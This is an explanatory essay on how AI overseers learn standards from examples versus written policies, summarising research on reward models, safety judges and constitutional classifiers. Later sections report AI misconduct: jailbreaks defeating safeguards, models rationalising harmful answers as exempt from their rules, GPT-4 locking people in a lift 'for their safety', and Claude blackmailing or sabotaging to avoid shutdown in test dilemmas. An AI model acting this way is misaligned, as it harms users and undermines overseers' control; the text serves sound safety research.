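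Written rules did not replace examples either. According to Klonick, moderators still had to learn which details of a post were relevant and to reason by example and analogy, much as lawyers do. Someone who has read a definition of a threat still needs practice to recognise one in a joke or a song lyric. Training on cases taught the moderators to apply their shared rules consistently.

A rule that everyone applies in the same way can still be a poor statement of the standard. A thousand moderators could easily apply the caretaker's rule about hoods consistently. Klonick begins her account with a case from 2016, when Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a girl running from a napalm attack because the child was naked. Facebook restored the picture after protests, including from Norway's prime minister. Moderators who followed the rule against child nudity would all have removed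 it, so their agreement would have been no evidence that the rule matched what Facebook wanted to forbid.

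## What overseers trained on examples carry over to new cases

The caretaker learned to stop hoods because both coats in the first week of term had them. Showing him more garments might not have helped, because extra examples can make an enforcer worse, even when every label is correct. Researchers found this by giving AI systems tests very like the hooded blanket.

### A missing combination

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a design from psychology. In their illustration, objects differ in colour and shape, but only colour determines their names. Green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps". A learner sees some combinations of colour and shape, then has to name one it has never seen, a green circle.

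The researchers compared three sets of training examples. The table translates them into the dress code, replacing colour with outdoor use, shape with hoods, and the green circle with the hooded blanket. The last column uses the generalised context model, with c set at 1 and each difference adding 1 to the distance.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's verdict on the blanket | Chance that a similarity learner allows it |
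|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Parka stopped, cardigan allowed | Depends on which feature it picks | 50% |
| Zero shot | Hoodless overcoat stopped, cardigan allowed | Allow | 73% |
| Partial exposure | Hoodless overcoat and parka stopped, cardigan allowed | Allow | 42% |

The partial-exposure set is the zero-shot set plus a parka. The parka gives a rule learner no reason to revise its rule, since outdoor use alone still explains every verdict. But it gives a similarity learner an example of a stopped garment with a hood, and the blanket resembles the parka as closely as it resembles the cardigan. Adding this correct example therefore lowers its chance of a correct verdict from 73 to 42 per cent.

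Dasgupta and colleagues measured this drop by subtracting a system's accuracy after partial exposure from its accuracy in the zero-shot condition, so a system that generalises by rule scores zero. They first checked the measure on statistical models whose methods they knew. A simple linear classifier scored zero, and a model that compares cases by similarity scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and wider networks relied more on similarity than narrow ones did.

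In another experiment, a small text network was trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When the training reviews never contained the word, the network correctly judged 84 per cent of the reviews that did. After partial exposure, when "film" had appeared in reviews of one kind but not the other, it got only 30.1 per cent right, which is worse than guessing, probably because a single word is much easier to detect than a reviewer's opinion. In the cue-conflict condition, where the word and the opinion always went together in training, the network followed the opinion only 19.7 per cent of the time.

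Networks trained on photographs of celebrities showed the same weakness. One had to recognise blond men as men, although it had seen none in training. It got 60 per cent right when the training set included blond women, and 75 per cent when the researchers left them out. The effect varied with the pair of features, but some of it remained even when both were equally easy to learn.

The drop disappeared when the researchers built other training sets in which hair colour and sex were just as strongly correlated overall, but every combination appeared at least sometimes. The correlation therefore cannot fully explain the result. Similarly, the caretaker would learn more from a few hooded cardigans than from another hundred parkas.

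### Cases in the prompt and cases in the weights

Developers can give a language model examples by training it on them, which changes the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, or by putting them in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses the partial-exposure test to compare the two methods in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

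The first experiments used small transformers trained on artificial data. When the transformers had learned the examples in training, they classified the combination missing from the examples entirely by rule. When they saw the examples in the prompt, they were equally likely to give either of the two labels that a learner relying on similarity would consider.

The first result seems to conflict with Dasgupta and colleagues' finding, because their networks also learned through their weights and still relied on similarity. The two studies used different kinds of network and different materials, and the artificial data made both features equally easy to read. It would be unwise to assume that training on cases always or never produces a rule.

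Chan and colleagues then gave the test to language models already trained on large amounts of text. The prompt described objects by shape and colour and labelled them with nonsense words. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, generalised partly by rule. A model with 7 billion did so less, and one with a billion relied almost entirely on similarity. The researchers suspect that large models learn to look for simple rules from natural language, because it has so much rule-like structure. In support, they found that a small transformer also generalised by rule from its prompt after they trained it on sequences that required a rule.

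*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports experiments on when a small transformer recalls its training cases and when it works out a new pattern. The transformer was trained to continue sequences of symbols, each generated by one of a fixed number of random processes. With few processes, it identified which one had generated the sequence and recalled how that process behaved. With many, it estimated the pattern from the sequence itself, which also worked for processes that were not in its training data. With an intermediate number, it first learned the general method, then shifted towards memorising as training continued. An overseer could change in the same way without its developers noticing if they checked only its accuracy on the training cases, because that would keep improving.

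Training on examples and putting them in a prompt also have different storage limits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves that training can store at most as many bits of information about the examples as there are in the parameters it adjusts. A million 16-bit parameters hold at most two megabytes. If training adjusts the whole model, the new cases share that space with everything the model learned before. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, but the model loses any that no longer fit in the text it can read at once.

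### Analogy in language models

The partial-exposure test needs a standard that depends on a single feature, but many standards are less simple. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied a less regular case, the endings that turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

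The researchers studied GPT-J, an early open language model whose training text is public. They invented 50 adjectives with each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "pepulative", and recorded which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability. They also fitted two simpler models to the nouns in GPT-J's training text. One infers rules about word endings, and the other, the generalised context model, compares each new adjective with stored ones.

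Both models matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings, where a rule and an analogy agree, so those endings are little help in determining which one GPT-J uses. On the irregular ending "-ous", the similarity model agreed with GPT-J 70.3 per cent of the time and the best rule model 65.7 per cent. On "-ive", also irregular, the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

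"Pepulative" illustrates the difference. The rule model predicted "pepulativity", because most words with the same ending take "-ity". The similarity model predicted "pepulativeness", because "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26. GPT-J also predicted "pepulativeness".

GPT-J was also more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even for the regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues take this as evidence against rules, since a rule that adds "-ness" to every adjective in "-ish" should work equally well for rare words. They conclude that none of the endings depends on a rule. This goes further than their evidence, because a model that combined a rule with remembered cases would also be more confident about words that were common in its training data. People in the experiments by Allen and Brooks knew a rule and were still influenced by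 remembered cases.

A similarity model that counted each known word once best matched 22 English speakers' judgements of the invented adjectives. GPT-J's choices fitted a version that counted every occurrence of a word. If AI overseers behave like GPT-J, a violation that appears a thousand times in the training data could have much more influence than one that appears once, although both are equally good evidence about the standard. Developers could reduce this risk by removing duplicates.

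It is hard to predict from these studies how a 2026 model would behave. Chan and colleagues found more rule-like behaviour in larger models, but Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people less than GPT-J did on the irregular endings (44 per cent for "-ive" and 40 per cent for "-ous"). Both studies used models far weaker than today's. Developers can run the partial-exposure test on their own overseers, since it needs only labelled cases and a combination of features to hold back.

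### Learning to enforce from punishments

Labelled examples usually come from someone hired to supply them. Two studies show how simulated agents can also learn to enforce a standard just by watching whom other agents punish, without anyone stating a rule.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone eats better if the group plants mainly one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents can punish each other with a beam. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see roughly what it has been doing.

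Each agent trains a classifier on every punishment in the group. The classifier takes what an agent saw just before it had the chance to punish, and predicts whether that agent punished. The agent receives a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would, and a penalty for punishing when it predicts that the group would not. It learns whom to punish at the same time as it learns how to avoid punishment.

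Groups of these agents planted more of a single colour than groups without the classifier and earned more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishments. They did not punish more often in the berry game, so the improvement must have come from how they punished. The classifiers amplified whatever pattern appeared by chance early on, and some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred.

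This is a clear case of enforcement learned entirely from examples. But the task was easy, because the agents could learn most of what they needed to know from another agent's colour. As in Hart's "scorer's discretion", they also could not all be wrong, because conduct in the simulation counts as a violation only if the group has punished similar conduct.

The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the researchers let them continue. The group's reward rose sharply, then fell. The researchers are not sure why, but one possibility is that once enforcement had stopped anyone from breaking the norm, the classifiers had no new examples of punishment to learn from and stopped classifying violations as wrong. Similarly, if nobody had worn a coat to lessons at a school for ten years, new teachers would not learn that coats were banned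 unless someone had written the rule down.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied whether a pointless rule could help agents learn a useful one. Their agents eat berries of 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on each berry is worth one point instead of four. Because of the delay, agents that had to discover the poisonous colour by themselves never learned to avoid it.

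In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour in the eyes of the others. An agent lost 20 points for firing the punishing beam and gained 35 if it hit a marked agent. Punishing raised its expected score only if the chance that the target was marked exceeded 20/35, or 57 per cent. Other groups had this taboo and a second one on a harmless berry, which the researchers called a silly rule.

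With the extra taboo, agents ate less poison throughout training. Their group earned more in the middle stages, but not at the end, when the burden of enforcing a useless rule may have cancelled the benefit. They also punished more accurately. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents after learning not to, but groups with both taboos did not. The extra taboo seems to have helped by giving agents more violations to practise on.

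The simulation marked the offenders, so these agents learned to recognise a mark, aim at whoever had it and leave others alone. They did not learn which conduct was wrong. It is as if the school in the dress code example attached a red light to every forbidden garment. The result supports the idea that enforcement is partly a skill that improves with practice on any rule, even a trivial one, but it provides little evidence about how an enforcer could learn a standard's limits.

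### What is right and what the labeller would approve

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents only had to predict what their group would punish. A reward model also learns to predict people's verdicts, but its developers usually want it to judge whether an answer is good. Its training labels can fit two standards, "what is right" and "what the labeller would approve".

Suppose a careful labeller marks 100 photographs of clothes as allowed or forbidden under a school's dress code. She mistakes long navy coats for blazers, so she marks five forbidden coats "allowed". A model that learned the dress code would agree with 95 of her labels, while one that learned her judgement would agree with all 100. Training adjusts a model to fit the labels, so it favours learning her judgement over learning the dress code.

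The size of that advantage depends on whether her mistakes follow a pattern. If a learner treats them as random errors that affect 5 per cent of labels, the probability of these exact 100 labels is 0.05^5 × 0.95^95, or about 1 in 400 million. If it has learned about her confusion over navy coats, it can predict every label. It would therefore keep treating the errors as random only if it had started with an extremely strong preference for the dress code. If her finger had slipped on five photographs instead, the errors would have no pattern, and the dress code would remain the best guide to her labels.

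Labellers' mistakes often follow patterns. A labeller comparing two medical answers may prefer the more confident one because she cannot check either. A reward model that learned this preference would give high scores to confident mistakes, and another model trained on those scores would learn to make them.

A developer could keep only the labels that people are sure of. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes this strategy, which relies on the model to generalise well from cases people can judge to cases they can't. It removes the reward for learning the labeller's mistakes. But both standards fit every remaining label, so which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn. In the film-review network, similarly, the word "film" was easier to learn than the reviewer's opinion.

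The labeller's view does not always distort the standard. The people who gave doubtful meals the benefit of the doubt may have understood the canteen's policy better than its wording expressed it. For a standard of taste or politeness, what is right may differ little from what sensible people would approve after some thought. The labeller's view and the standard differ most clearly when the labeller can get a fact wrong, such as whether a computer program works.

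### Reward models on unfamiliar cases

Clymer and colleagues tested how reward models trained on one kind of case would judge another. Developers cannot directly measure whether a model judges correctly where people cannot check it, so the researchers used cases people can check as substitutes. They built 69 pairs of datasets, each with one set for training and a different one for testing. The reward models, based on Meta's LLaMA, chose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time.

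In one of the more impressive results, a model trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks was right 84 per cent of the time on questions about American history. The programming tasks could hardly have taught it any history, so it seemed to have learned a general idea of following instructions.

More careful tests undermined that explanation. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks, and told the model not to answer in capitals, even though it would receive $100 if it did. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often chose the wrong response when the instruction included a bribe like this. They tended to favour whatever a person might plausibly write on the internet, including answers that showed human biases. This preference partly explains the good result on history, because a correct answer is usually more typical of ordinary text than an incorrect one.

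Clymer and colleagues also proposed a measure that separates what training added from what the model could already do. Suppose a reward model gets 72 per cent right on new cases, and would get 90 per cent right if the developers trained it on those cases directly. It has shown 72/90, or 80 per cent, of its ability. If choosing the response that the original language model finds more probable would have been right 63 per cent of the time, the training contributed only (72 − 63)/90, or 10 per cent, of that ability.

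The GENIES benchmark contains the 15 hardest pairs. Methods that worked with the model's internal representations did better than ordinary training, but still scored close to chance or below it on six of the 15. These models are now old, and the 84 and 10 per cent cases suggest different lessons. Good performance on a distant topic does not show which standard a model has learned, because the competing standards may still agree there.

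Other kinds of reward model have failed in similar ways. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an agent had to stay on a road and keep off the grass. Its reward model, trained on people's preferences, could no longer guide it reliably when both the road and the grass changed colour. The researchers think the model had probably learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. Some participants had also justified their preferences, and the safety gains from these justifications remained after such changes.

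*Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a model that scores a robot's progress from camera images. The model had learned from examples of a robot opening a drawer. When it had to compare stages of closing a drawer, its accuracy fell from 93 to 51 per cent, which is almost chance. The training set was small, so a model trained on a larger one might not fail in the same way. But the two tasks look very similar, even though an open drawer means success in the first and failure in the second.

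How a model reaches its judgement may also affect how well it handles new cases. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two models that estimate how well another model's attempt at a problem will turn out. One gives a number directly, and the other generates text first. The second was only modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but its advantage grew on less familiar ones, and its error was less than half as large on a set of competition mathematics problems. These models predict success rather than judge conduct, so the result is only indirect evidence about overseers.

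Developers also change the cases a reward model has to score when they use it to train another model, because that model starts to produce outputs unlike those the labellers saw as it learns to get high scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the resulting difference in accuracy a reward-model generalisation gap. It warns that a reward model can do well on held-back examples and still fail systematically on one group of prompts. A reward model that is wrong about every case in a group making up 4 per cent of the test set, and right about the rest, still scores 96 per cent. The model in training may then learn to produce mostly cases of that kind, because they score higher than they should. A written standard does not remove this danger, since *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that scores from graders with written rubrics kept rising after an independent measure of quality had begun to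 fall.

### Reasons for optimism

People who expect examples to be enough can point out that the language models used as overseers today are trained on an enormous amount of text before they are trained to judge, and that the labelled cases are a tiny fraction of that text. Clymer and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the later training mostly selects concepts a model already has. They also note that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, did remarkably well on instructions in Spanish and on programming, although few of its training examples involved either.

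If that is right, a few hundred examples may be enough. A door trained only on photographs would have to learn the concept of outdoor clothing from them, but a language model has already been trained on text about coats, weather and cloakrooms. The examples need only indicate which of its existing concepts the school means. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal, which also suggests that language models have some of the concepts an overseer needs.

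Pretraining also teaches a model what people tend to approve, including their common mistakes. This makes both standards, what is right and what people approve, easier to learn, so a developer still needs examples that separate them. In the GENIES tests, models preferred typical internet answers, which suggests that a model can learn the wrong one. It helps to include cases where experts have found the truth but ordinary labellers would get it wrong, because the correct labels then fit only the standard of what is right.

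Optimists also hope that evaluators trained on easy problems will be able to judge hard ones. This would be useful because people can reliably label easy problems, and checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Clymer and colleagues tested the idea with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the picture that completes a pattern. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to judge answers to easy puzzles, and it then judged 75 per cent of significantly harder ones correctly.

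A judge that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would also score 75 per cent. The model had carried over something useful but was far from reliable. The result is from 2023, and a stronger model might do much better. We also can't tell from the overall score which standard the model carried over. It may have applied the right one and found some puzzles too difficult, or it may have favoured answers that would fool a person. To find out, researchers could compare its mistakes with those people make on the same puzzles. If it had learned what labellers would approve, it should make many of the same mistakes, even on puzzles it could solve.

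## Written policies compared with labelled examples in AI overseers

An overseer that learns a school's dress code from labelled photographs must work out which of its existing concepts the school has in mind. The written code can name the concept, so an overseer that reads it might do better than one that has seen only photographs. OpenAI published some evidence on this in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges content against a written policy.

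### A judge that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests in which several models had to classify a text under multiple policies at once. A model's answer counted as correct only if its verdicts on all the policies matched the reference labels. OpenAI also ran the models on two older test sets, one from its 2022 research on moderation and another, ToxicChat, made from people's messages to a chatbot.

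| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on the 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

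A judge can score only 46.3 per cent overall and still be right about each policy most of the time, because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were ten policies and a judge's mistakes on them were independent, a judge that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each policy would score 46.3 per cent overall, and one that was right 89.4 per cent of the time would score 32.5 per cent. OpenAI did not say how many policies it used, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation properly.

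The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that break the policy with the share of violations that the judge flags. If 90 per cent of the texts a judge flags break the policy, and it flags 70 per cent of all violations, its F1 score is about 79 per cent.

All six models were given written instructions, so access to the text doesn't explain the differences between them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are the two gpt-oss models with further training in applying policies. That training raised their scores by 12 to 14 points on OpenAI's internal test, which fits Ryle's view that someone could know every rule of chess and still play badly. The gain was only about 2.5 to 4 points on the two older sets, so the models may have learned how OpenAI writes and reads its own policies, as well as a more general skill.

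OpenAI also admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still classify content better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures for the gap, but the admission is important because OpenAI was promoting the policy-reading method. The classifiers may do better because people who label that many cases under a policy also settle thousands of small questions it leaves open, much as the people who judged school meals gave doubtful plates the benefit of the doubt. A classifier can learn those decisions from the labels, whereas a model given only the policy text has to guess them.

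OpenAI recommends the policy-reading judge when a harm is new or changing, when developers have too few samples to train a classifier, and when a good explanation matters more than speed. For example, if a pupil wore the first wearable blanket a school had seen, the head of year could add a sentence about blankets to the handbook that evening, long before the school had enough photographs to train a classifier. However, reading and reasoning about a policy for every case takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of the total.

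Other developers now offer judges of this kind. Users can describe a risk to IBM's Granite Guardian in a prompt without retraining it, according to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026). OpenAI has begun to publish policies as well as models. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of safety rules for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a judge that receives a numbered list of rules and a record of an AI agent's actions, and names the rules the agent broke. The numbers have no meaning outside that list, so the judge can't succeed by learning that rule 3 is usually about violence. A version with 4 billion parameters correctly decided whether there was a violation 89.3 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 71.8 per cent on another. This gap is a reason not to rely on any single figure for how well a model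 applies unfamiliar policies.

A judge that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the material it is judging. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51 per cent. Before their extra training, the figures were 78 and 64 per cent. The test used ordinary chat, which is not what the models are for. To guard against hidden instructions, AdaGuard puts the policy in the system instructions and marks the record as untrusted.

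### Whether the judge uses the policy

A judge model can give the right verdict without using the policy it was given. Most language models would call a death threat unacceptable whether or not a rule mentioned threats. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss et al., 2024) studied an early form of this problem by giving judge models increasingly detailed instructions about the quality they were supposed to assess. Highly detailed instructions brought the models' scores only a little closer to people's. Sometimes a measure of how predictable the text was to the model, which used no instructions, agreed with people better. Those models are now old, and they could have learned to recognise qualities such as coherence from ordinary text.

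Deleting a rule tests more directly whether an enforcer relies on the written policy. If someone deleted only the ban on outdoor clothing from a school handbook, a head of year who worked from the handbook would start allowing parkas. *LPG* (2026) reports a rule-deletion experiment on three AI judges. Two were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and one of these reasons at length before answering. The third was DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply policies. DynaGuard's standard prompt, reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026), contains numbered rules and an instruction to give a verdict of pass or fail.

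When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three judges passed nearly everything and their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, which suggests they depended on the text. The researchers then took cases that broke a rule and removed only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 82 per cent of cases, the ordinary version in 64 per cent, and DynaGuard in only 36 per cent.

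The specially trained judge therefore seems to have relied least on the particular rule. It flagged nothing unless it was given some policy, but it often continued to flag conduct that no remaining rule forbade. Training on many policies may have taught it what violations usually look like, in which case it was partly generalising from examples even when it had a written policy. The comparison with the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B is less clear. That model judged poorly even with the full policy, with an F1 of only 26.9 per cent, and its "safe" verdicts may simply reflect a tendency to flag very little.

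A developer can check whether a clause in a policy matters by deleting or reversing it and seeing which of the AI judge's verdicts change. The judge's written reasons cannot replace this test. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard may contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it is supposed to interpret.

### One constitution and several readings

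A judge that does use the policy still has to interpret it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. When the researchers told it some time had passed, it let them out, because keeping them there now seemed to risk doing more harm than good.

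To measure how much judges differ, the researchers had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations, from a collection called WildChat, complied with each of 56 rules. The rules came from Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's published list of principles for the AI model's conduct. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. On the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of cases. This rule is hard to apply because it is unclear whether an ordinary reply, such as a soup recipe, indicates such a desire.

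He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when five judges split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. They then tested two ways of reducing disagreement, both borrowed from law, each on 5,000 conversations.

One approach was to tell every AI judge how to interpret the rules. The researchers turned principles that American courts use to interpret statutes into 12 short instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tried each instruction on the five rules that had divided the models most. Judges with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many of the instructions improved agreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few improved it on the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models tended to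 read rules broadly, though not every rule.

A school could use the same remedy for the hooded blanket by telling its teachers how to interpret the rule. Teachers told to follow the wording would allow the blanket, while teachers told to consider the rule's purpose would at least be arguing about the same question. Agreement among the teachers would not show that the school had given them the right instruction.

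The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers gave a small model a rule and three conversations where readings of the rule had differed, and asked it for ten new versions. A larger model applied each version under all 12 reading instructions, and the version that produced the least disagreement went into the next round. The researchers also trained a model to make such revisions, rewarding it for agreement and penalising it for changing too much of the text. Average disagreement fell for all five rules they tried, from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

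One of these rules, "minimize overall threats to humanity", became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. With 12 readings per conversation, disagreement would be 0.413 if one reading dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about 8 per cent of conversations.

Some of the improvement may come from changing the standard. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while the revised rule only forbids replies that "promote or condone" them. The soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, but read literally, it breaks the original because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues accept that their method makes judgements more consistent but doesn't guarantee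 that those judgements match what the rule's author intended.

### Turning a constitution into labelled examples

A developer can also use a written standard to produce examples for training the overseer. Anthropic introduced an early version of this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As He and colleagues describe it, a model first answers harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer under a principle picked at random from the constitution, the model revises the answer, and the developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judge model chooses the one in each pair that better fits a random principle. These choices replace the human preferences used to train an ordinary reward model.

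The judge uses the written policy when labelling examples, and the policy affects the model in training only through those labels. If the judge takes "harm" to mean physical harm in one case and hurt feelings in the next, the model is trained on inconsistent labels, with no indication that the judge used two meanings.

Anthropic later used the same idea to build overseers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began with a constitution that listed kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and kinds to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of each kind. They varied these by translating them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Finally, they trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the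 model's answers. In Anthropic's automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against a protected one. The protection required about 24 per cent more computing.

This design avoids some of the weaknesses of both methods. The classifiers are faster than a judge that reasons about a policy, and developers can change the standard by editing the constitution and generating new examples. Developers can also request examples of combinations that ordinary data lack. A school that trained its door this way could request pictures of hooded cardigans and hoodless overcoats, which the caretaker needed. But the classifier's accuracy on cases missing from the generated examples is as uncertain as that of any other enforcer trained on examples.

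Rules written as computer code can supply labels too. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues 13 ways to join a language model to a program that applies rules exactly. In one, the program provides labels, examples and grades from which a model learns. In another, the model only reads documents and reports facts, such as the customer's name in a contract, and quotes the words that support them. The program can check that those words occur in the document before it accepts a fact, and only the program decides what follows from that fact.

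That second arrangement gives a verdict that anyone can trace. It also separates finding the facts from applying the rule, a separation that produced more violations in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues. Handschuh and colleagues report that in some of their measurements a model alone did as well as or better than the combination.

### Learning the policy by heart

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's method of training a model on its policies. The developers give a model a request with the relevant part of the safety specification, and ask it to reason about the specification before answering. Another model, which also has the specification, discards poor answers. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them.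 Finally, a judge with access to the specification rewards good answers. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests, without anyone having to write example answers.

A model trained in this way explicitly represents the standard by the ordinary test, since it can state and cite the rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what happens to such rules under pressure. They first trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about the rules in a short constitution, then trained it on the constitution by a similar method. The constitution required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also included two preferences new to the model, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. Afterwards the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and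 American companies.

The researchers then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this training, it gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for the same model without a constitution. By 120 steps, the two rates were about equal.

The constitution-trained models had retained their rules, but in 92 per cent of their harmful answers their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply. In one case, the reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". In another, about using stolen credit cards, it described the crime as non-lethal and therefore not seriously harmful. The model without a constitution produced arguments of this kind in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not bring refusals close to their earlier level.

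Wittgenstein pointed out that any action can be made to accord with a rule on some interpretation, and these models learned to find the interpretations that training rewarded. The training was deliberately artificial, and the experiment used one fairly small model. Still, it shows that an AI system can quote a rule, reason about it at length, and reach a verdict that doesn't depend on it. An overseer trained on rewards that happened to favour lenient verdicts could fail in the same way. People would at least have a chance to notice the failure if the overseer gave written reasons rather than only a score.

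### Precedents beside the policy

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2024) describe a system that finds past cases similar to a new one and shows them, with their verdicts, to the person or language model deciding it. The instructions may treat these precedents as binding. Chen and Zhang tested the system with five groups and communities, each with its own standard. In four of the five, decisions made from precedents matched the group's own judgements significantly better than decisions made from written rules. The benefit was larger when the precedents were binding and when the decision-maker saw more of them.

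Precedents help most where a policy is vague. A newcomer to a forum would learn very little from a rule against "low-effort posts", but a good deal from 20 posts that the moderators removed or kept. Developers can also easily change the standard by adding or withdrawing decisions, without retraining.

However, the search for similar cases can mislead. For the hooded blanket, it would probably return the parka and the hooded raincoat, which were both stopped. A judge that could also read the words "outdoor clothing" would have a reason to set those precedents aside. A developer can supply both the rule and the precedents.

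### Whether reasons carry further than examples

Several groups have asked whether a model that learns the reasons for a rule will handle new situations better than one that sees only examples of good conduct. Most of their experiments test a model's own behaviour, so they are indirect evidence about overseers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) found that large models could learn to be harmless from feedback based on a single principle, roughly that they should do what is best for humanity. Longer lists of specific principles still gave better control over particular harms.

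The strongest evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of good conduct in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 per cent.

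The researchers then produced new transcripts by telling the model to think carefully about its values, and removed that instruction before training. The model declined to misbehave in all of these transcripts, as it had before, but now explained its decision in ethical terms. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The result was similar when every set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

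In a third set of transcripts, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. This result is especially relevant here because an adviser, like an enforcer, assesses what someone else might do. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution in view. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

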